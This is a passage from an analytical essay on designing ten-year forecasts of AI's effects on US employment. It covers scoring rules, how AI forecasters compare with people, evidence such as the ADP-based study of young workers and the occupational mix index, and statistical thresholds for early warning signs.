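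Another approach scores forecasters against each other. Metaculus' Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, so it still requires the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which doesn't require the outcome, the organizers split forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pay each person for accurately predicting the other group's median. If both groups work carefully from the same evidence, each person's best prediction of the other group's median is their own honest estimate.

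Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement. A forecaster who sees a 20 percent chance of collapse but expects the other group to say 5 percent scores better by saying 5. The method is therefore least reliable for unusual views, which may be the ones that matter most if AI transforms work. It works better as a supplement to accuracy prizes than as a replacement.

Organizers can also pay people for their time and the quality of their reasoning. This suits long-range surveys such as Karger and colleagues', which asked about 2050. The Hub's comment prize awards $5,000 to the eight best contributors, whether or not their predictions come true. A well-argued comment can still be wrong, but written reasons will let readers in 2036 see whether a forecaster who was right about nurses based the prediction on patients' preferences or on staffing laws.

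How organizers divide a prize can also tempt forecasters to exaggerate. In an essay on incentive problems in forecasting tournaments, Sempere points out that trying to finish among the top few is different from trying to be accurate, especially when there are few questions. Metaculus instead pays in proportion to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score, and pays nothing if the total is negative. It considers this essentially proper when there are enough independent questions.

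Squaring total scores rewards gambling when there are few independent questions. Suppose honest forecasts would give someone a certain total of 10, which squares to 100. If they bet everything on one story about AI, they have an even chance of a total of 0 or 20. The average total is still 10, but the average square is 200, so the gamble roughly doubles the expected prize.

### Why 93 questions are only a few tests

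If AI progresses quickly, it will move the answers to most of the Hub's questions together. Someone who expected slow progress would then be wrong about developers, lawyers, hours and wages for the same reason. Bosse and colleagues likewise note that correlation between questions weakens a test. If every pair of scores has the correlation $\rho$, then $n$ questions carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

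independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 93 questions are worth about 3.3 independent ones and the 24-question set about 3.0. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 93 questions are worth only about nine.

A ten-year set can expose forecasters who were confidently wrong, but it has far too few questions to identify small differences in skill among sensible ones. If the right probability is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 will have a Brier penalty 0.01 lower per question, on average, than one who says 60. The standard deviation of that difference is about 0.09 per question, so it would take roughly 340 independent questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error.

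Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament. This stops one cause from dominating the ranking but doesn't add evidence. Forecasting differences between groups helps more, because most of the effect of a recession would cancel out. Asking the same questions about other countries would add some independent evidence, because their laws and populations differ, though they would all have much the same AI.

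### How accurate are AI forecasters?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The Pros led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

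Questions built from economic data favor AI even more. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, generates some of its questions automatically from sources such as FRED, a large database of US economic series. AI systems matched superforecasters on this type of question in May 2026. By July, 17 systems ranked above them in preliminary results, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last gave answers in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The preliminary ranking typically appears about ten days after a system enters, so it reflects forecasts only days ahead.

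More capable models also forecast better. On the questions that AI agents wrote for Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, where lower is better. About 29 percent of the questions resolved "yes", so forecasting 29 percent on every question would have scored about 0.21.

The most direct test on labor data used models that are now far out of date. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models to predict an index of online job postings in 55 US sectors for 2024 and 2025. They compared the results with a moving average, which predicts each value as the mean of the previous three. For yearly figures, GPT-4o-mini's best setup had a typical error of about 26 points, compared with 39 for the moving average. For quarterly figures, the moving average had an error of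 about 23 points, compared with 35 for the best model. The moving average is a weak baseline for yearly data because it lags whenever postings rise or fall steadily.

Nobody has tested any AI system on ten-year labor forecasts made in advance. A researcher could ask a current model to forecast 2025 from 2015 data, but the model's training data include what happened in between. Osborn and colleagues saw signs of this problem in a second dataset, on AI-related jobs worldwide. GPT-4o-mini's average squared error for 2020–24, which its training data mostly covered, was less than half its error for 2023–24.

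An AI forecaster would still be useful. Organizers could store a model with downloadable weights in 2026, have it answer all 24 questions and the conditional ones, and score it in 2036 beside the people. Because the same model would answer every question, the gap between its main and stagnation forecasts couldn't come from a change in who took part. Newer models could answer the same questions each year at little cost. Adding as many bots as possible wouldn't help, though. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the Pros and did far worse than a team of the ten best bots.

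## Which data would show large effects of AI first

The first questions in the 24-question set will resolve in 2031, when a student who started nursing school this year will probably have graduated. Some other data should show a large effect of AI sooner, but the series that move earliest tend to be the noisiest. Forecasters can still use them if they decide beforehand how large a change must be, and how long it must last, to count.

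### Why firms stop hiring before they dismiss people

A firm that needs fewer people can usually shrink by not replacing workers who quit. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that 2.1 percent of American workers quit their jobs in October 2026. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees that stopped hiring would be down to about 900 in five months. It would pay no severance, and it could start hiring again if the AI performed worse than expected. The layoff rate in October was only 1 percent, close to a historic low, so layoff data would not have shown firms shrinking this way.

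A cut in hiring reduces the number of young workers first, because nearly everyone in the youngest age group is a recent hire. Suppose people enter a profession at 22 and retire at 62, with equal numbers at each age, and firms reduce their intake by a fifth. After four years there are 20 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25 but only 2 percent fewer workers overall, and nobody over 25 has lost a job. After eight years the 20 percent drop extends to age 29, and the profession is 4 percent smaller. High interest rates could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone isn't enough to tell why firms hired less.

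Hiring may even fall before a firm deploys any AI tools. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), a monthly report from a company that sells workforce data, points out that firms may adjust their hiring plans in advance.

### Nine indicators in rough order

| Indicator | When it should move | What makes it noisy or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| AI use at work | Usually first | Wording of surveys; people can use AI and keep their jobs |
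| Job postings | Within months of a change in hiring plans | Interest rates and business confidence |
| Freelance work and hours | Within months | Public surveys reach few freelancers |
| Hiring of young workers | Within a year or two | Any hiring slowdown looks similar |
| Occupational mix | After several years of lower hiring | Sampling error; trends older than AI |
| Wages | After employment changes | Composition effects |
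| Unemployment | When people can't find other work | Recessions |
| Productivity | After firms have reorganized | Large swings and revisions |
| Labor's share of income | Last | Decades-old trends |

This order follows from the mechanism, but it may not hold everywhere. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on labor, similarly distinguishes time savings on single tasks, which appear quickly, from changes that depend on reorganizing firms and retraining workers. Lee also notes that government statistics come out late and fewer people now respond to the surveys behind them, while private data are faster and more detailed but cover a selective set of firms or workers.

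Estimates of AI use vary widely. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), compares several. About 20 percent of firms use AI according to the Census Bureau, while over 50 percent of the customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, pay for it. More than 40 percent of workers say they use it on the job, and a survey of executives puts use at over 80 percent. Much of the difference comes from whether a survey counts firms or people. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each don't, 10 percent of firms use it, but 91 percent of employees work for a firm that does. The Census Bureau also reworded its question in November 2025, so its figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. AI use is also a poor measure of its effect on jobs. Only 5 percent of firms told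 the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

Trends in job postings can reverse within weeks. Revelio Labs put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 40 percent in July 2026 and at 29 percent in September. In October, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two sectors with many jobs that AI could affect. Their combined rise exceeded the 214,000 increase in the whole economy. The timing of earlier falls also makes them hard to attribute to AI. The Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study in which postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose.

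Freelance work and employees' hours could change as early as job postings. A client can drop a freelance designer overnight, and a manager can cut shifts without dismissing anyone. But neither OEWS nor the CPS can track freelancers in most individual occupations.

Wages and unemployment should react later. Employers seldom cut the pay of people they keep, and average pay can rise at first because the mix of workers changes. A graduate who can't get a job at an insurer may work in a restaurant or stay in school, and neither choice adds to unemployment. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, surveyed 120 economists and other experts in July 2026. A small majority expected AI to reduce employment at least slightly within a year, but the panel's average forecast for unemployment at the end of 2026 was only about 4.4 percent. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October.

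Companies' explanations for layoffs are a poor substitute for any of these series. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that US employers attributed 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5 percent of the cuts they announced. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, thinks some executives blame AI because investors would rather hear that than an admission of bad management. A count of "AI layoffs" could therefore rise because more executives were using this excuse, even if AI wasn't causing more layoffs.

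### The canaries study

The best-known evidence of an early effect concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for about one in six American workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment in each group by age. Their main analysis kept only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so that a firm switching to another payroll provider would not look like layoffs.

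They revised the study in August 2026 with data through June. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11 percent since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the three less exposed groups, employment of people the same age had grown by about 10 percent. The shortfall of the exposed group is therefore

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx19\text{ percent}.$$

With data through July 2025, the same measure was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the adjustment came from lower hiring, as the mechanism predicts, and base pay hardly changed.

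Nearly half of the 19 percent shortfall comes from growth in the comparison group. Without that growth, it would be 11 percent. The less exposed occupations include home health aides, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated monthly, shows the number of young aides growing faster than the number of older ones. An aging population that needs more aides would widen the gap even if no insurer or software company changed its hiring plans, but it can't explain the 11 percent fall.

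*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the revision's new results, distinguishes codified from tacit knowledge. People can learn codified knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while they pick up tacit knowledge through practice and mentoring. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the idea that experienced judgment holds its value, but juniors acquire tacit knowledge by doing junior work. If firms stop hiring juniors, there will be fewer experienced people in fifteen years, and their pay could rise because they are scarce.

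Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they can't yet establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also show a gap, but they depend more on the choice of method.

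Something other than AI probably explains much of the decline before 2024. AI could do little office work in 2022, and with the researchers' fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of the widening since then, because models had improved and interest rates had already peaked.

### The occupational mix index

Researchers at the Budget Lab and Brookings looked for a large effect across the whole economy instead. They used the occupational mix index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to turn one date's distribution of jobs into another's:

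$$D=\frac12\sum_i\left|s_{i1}-s_{i0}\right|,$$

where $s_{i0}$ and $s_{i1}$ are occupation $i$'s shares of all jobs at the two dates. In an invented economy with three occupations, the calculation looks like this:

| | Share in 2022 | Share in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 42% | −8 |
| Managers | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | +3 |

Ignoring their signs, the changes add up to 16 points. This sum counts each mover twice, once leaving and once arriving, so the formula halves it to 8. Eight of every 100 workers would have to move, all of them out of clerical jobs.

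The index ignores direction, so a shift of 8 points into clerical work would give the same result. It also measures only the mix of occupations. If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in each of the three occupations, every share would stay the same and the index would be zero.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* covers the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs changed slightly faster than in the early years of office computers and of the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that their method might miss small effects, though it would detect large ones.

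SIEPR found equally little sign of an AI effect on unemployment. Between 2022 and 2026 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting large numbers of office workers out of work, the rise should be clearly larger in the most exposed fifth.

### How both results can be right

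The shortfall among young workers is large for them and small for the economy. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The two most exposed groups of occupations held 66 percent of all jobs in the sample. If the same was true of young workers, a 19 percent shortfall comes to

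$$0.074\times0.66\times0.19\approx0.9\text{ percent}$$

of all jobs. Even if every missing worker had moved to a less exposed occupation, the occupational mix index would have risen by less than one point in three and a half years. The mix of US jobs normally changes by about that much in a single year, judging by the BLS figures for 2014–24.

Sampling error makes an effect of that size even harder to see. Suppose the CPS sampled 60,000 workers a month, spread evenly across 400 occupations. Chance alone would then produce an index of about 4.6 percent between two months even if nothing had changed, because the formula turns every error, up or down, into a positive number. Combining a year of data greatly reduces this error, and using broad occupational groups reduces it further but hides shifts within each group.

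If firms mainly hire fewer beginners, unemployment rates grouped by exposure to AI will barely reflect it. The CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who waited tables through college and can't find work as an analyst counts as an unemployed waiter, in a less exposed occupation. Someone who has never had a job has no occupation in the data. The drop in hiring should affect the unemployment rate for recent graduates, which SIEPR puts at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

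Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is harder to reconcile with an effect of AI. It found no strong link between firms' use of AI and the decline in young workers' employment. Workers who used AI spent their time on different tasks, but their employment, hours and earnings did not change. One possible explanation is that firms hired fewer beginners in anticipation of AI, whether or not they had adopted it. Another is that the study compared firms by whether they encouraged staff to use AI, which is a poor measure of whether they automated the work. A third is that something else, such as interest rates or remote work, reduced hiring in both Denmark and the United States.

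American studies of firms don't establish the effect of AI, because firms that buy AI already differ from other firms. In a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited by Stanford Digital Economy Lab, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. In another, cited in the SIEPR brief, firms that paid for AI grew by 10 percent over two years. Both findings could be accurate, since a firm can grow while hiring fewer juniors.

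The evidence rules out mass displacement up to mid-2026 and makes a modest effect on entry-level hiring more likely than not. Most disagreement is about what happens next.

### Missing white-collar jobs

The newest estimate of a larger effect comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have 33.4 million if they had kept growing along their 2005–19 path. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* argues that employers never hired the missing 1.5 million people. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, while it hardly changed in the rest of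 the economy.

The estimated gap of 1.5 million jobs depends on what would have happened without AI, the pandemic or higher interest rates, which nobody can observe. If white-collar jobs had been on course to grow half a percentage point a year more slowly since 2019, the estimate would shrink by about 1.1 million. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a gap of 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by comparing employment in information, finance and professional and business services with its pre-pandemic trend. Professional and business services accounted for about 2 million of that shortfall.

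White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other jobs have grown by 4.4 million. This actual fall is a better basis for a forecast because measuring it requires no trend line. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes.

Then, in October, professional and business services added about 70,000 jobs. A recruitment economist quoted in Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) called it a real reversal. In the same report, a manager at Robert Half, a staffing firm, said that companies increasingly want people who can offer judgment and communication alongside AI. The manager has an interest in saying so, because staffing firms earn their money by placing people. One good month is also well within the normal variation of these figures.

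### Productivity and labor's share of income

If AI let firms produce much more with fewer people, output per worker would rise, and eventually workers would get a smaller share of national income. Levanon sees the beginning of this in information, finance and professional services. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in these sectors had fallen by 1.9 percent since November 2022, while their output kept growing. Levanon argues that these sectors have been driving a surge in productivity across the economy.

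Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) tests for such a surge with rules its researchers wrote in advance. They follow 12 indicators, including productivity, interest rates, electricity generation and the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. For each indicator, they fit a statistical model to data up to 2019 and simulate many possible paths after 2019 without a transformation. A reading above 80 percent of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95 percent as strong evidence.

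In July 2026, four of the 12 indicators showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. If nothing unusual were happening, there would be about two mild readings and fewer than one strong one on average. But both strong readings, for the capital share and for the share of software and research in business assets, continue rises that began long before generative AI. The researchers compare each indicator with its 2010 level instead of extending its trend, so an old trend eventually counts as evidence even if it doesn't speed up. Productivity growth showed no break from recent levels, which weighs against Levanon's surge, though a gain in a few sectors might not stand out in the national figure. The researchers conclude that there is no decisive evidence yet.

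### False alarms and late alarms

Monthly data tempt people to react to every release. Suppose a forecaster raises an alarm whenever a series is at least two standard deviations worse than normal, where the standard deviation describes its ordinary monthly variation. Chance alone produces such a reading in about 2.3 percent of months. Over a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.0228)^{12}\approx24\text{ percent}.$$

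Someone who followed nine unrelated series this way would have a false alarm in 92 percent of years.

Requiring two bad months in a row cuts the yearly risk of a false alarm in one series to about $11\times0.0228^2$, or 0.6 percent, but it also means detecting a real change later. If a real change gives each month a probability $p$ of crossing the line, the average wait is $1/p$ months for a single crossing and $(1+p)/p^2$ months for two in a row. For a change of two standard deviations, $p$ is one half and the wait grows from two months to six. For a change of one standard deviation, $p$ is 16 percent and the wait grows from six months to almost four years.

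Averaging works better for slow changes. The average of 12 independent months varies only about 0.29 times as much as a single month, so the forecaster can set the line at three standard deviations of the average and still catch fairly small shifts:

| | One month beyond two standard deviations | Two such months running | 12-month average beyond three of its own standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
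| Chance of a false alarm in a year | 24% | 0.6% | Just under 1% |
| Wait after a shift of one standard deviation | 6 months | 46 months | About 10 months |
| Wait after a shift of two | 2 months | 6 months | About 5 months |
| Wait after a shift of three | 1 month | 3 months | About 4 months |

The shortfall among young workers widened by four points in about a year, which suggests gradual change and favors using the average. The two-month rule would be better for a sudden wave of dismissals, and a forecaster can use both.

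These figures assume that one month's error is independent of the next, which is rarely true. The CPS interviews many of the same households in consecutive months, and a payroll sample contains the same firms. If the correlation between neighboring months is 0.8, a false reading has a roughly 40 percent chance of repeating the following month, instead of 2 percent, so the second month provides much less protection than the table implies. To account for this, forecasters can apply a proposed rule to data from before 2020 and count how often it would have raised an alarm.

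### Thresholds to write down now

Each threshold except the one for unemployment applies to a 12-month average, and all of them expire at the end of 2030. The groups of relational and judgment roles and the comparison group are the ones fixed for the 24 questions. "Behind" means the shortfall since November 2026, calculated as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do.

| What it would suggest | Threshold | Source | Situation in 2026 |
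|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring gap is spreading to older workers | Workers aged 26 to 30 in exposed occupations fall 10% behind those in less exposed ones | ADP payroll data | Faint signs of a gap up to age 34 |
| Exposed workers are losing jobs in large numbers | Unemployment since 2022 has risen at least 1 point more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, two quarters running | CPS | It has risen 0.08 points less |
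| Jobs are changing unusually fast | The occupational mix index over three years exceeds every three-year value from 1985 to 2019 | CPS, broad groups | Slightly faster than in earlier technological shifts |
| Relational roles are beginning to give way | Workers aged 22 to 25 in relational roles fall 10% behind the comparison group and below their own 2026 number | ADP payroll data | Young home health aides are increasing |
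| Judgment roles are beginning to give way | Workers aged 35 and over in judgment roles fall 5% behind the comparison group and below their own 2026 number | ADP payroll data | Experienced workers are increasing where knowledge is tacit |

The last two thresholds use different ages because a fall in demand for human care would probably appear first among young workers, and a fall in demand for human judgment among older ones. A young home health aide does much the same work as an older one, so if families began to accept machines, agencies would first hire fewer young aides. In law or finance, juniors do much of the codified work, so a fall in their numbers may mean only that software drafts the documents. The people whose judgment clients pay for are mostly older. A cut in entry-level hiring that began now would take about a decade to reach workers over 35, so a 5 percent shortfall among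 them by 2030 would mean that firms were dismissing experienced people or not replacing those who left.

Requiring the group to fall below its own 2026 number guards against the weakness in the 19 percent figure. Suppose the index for experienced workers in judgment roles goes from 100 to 98 while the comparison group goes from 100 to 104. The shortfall is $1-98/104$, or 5.8 percent, and the alarm goes off. If the two indexes were 101 and 107, the shortfall would be 5.6 percent, but the alarm would not go off because the number of people in judgment roles would have risen.

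November 2026 is a better base than November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, because the *Canaries Dashboard* uses a five-year window that moves forward every month. Under the current method, November 2022 will drop out of the sample in late 2027. The dashboard also shows separate results for only a few individual occupations, so Stanford would have to agree to run the calculation for the fixed lists.

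If it didn't, the CPS could replace the payroll data, but with less precision. If relational roles account for a tenth of all jobs, the survey would reach about 440 people aged 22 to 25 in those roles each month, and the monthly estimate of their number would have a standard error of nearly 5 percent. With yearly averages, a 10 percent shortfall would be barely detectable.

Causes other than AI can still affect when the relational threshold is crossed. An aging population could delay the crossing, and a cut to Medicaid could cause it. If the threshold is crossed, the organizers should therefore investigate before anyone announces that human care has lost its value. They could run the task survey for home health aides that same year instead of waiting for the next scheduled round.
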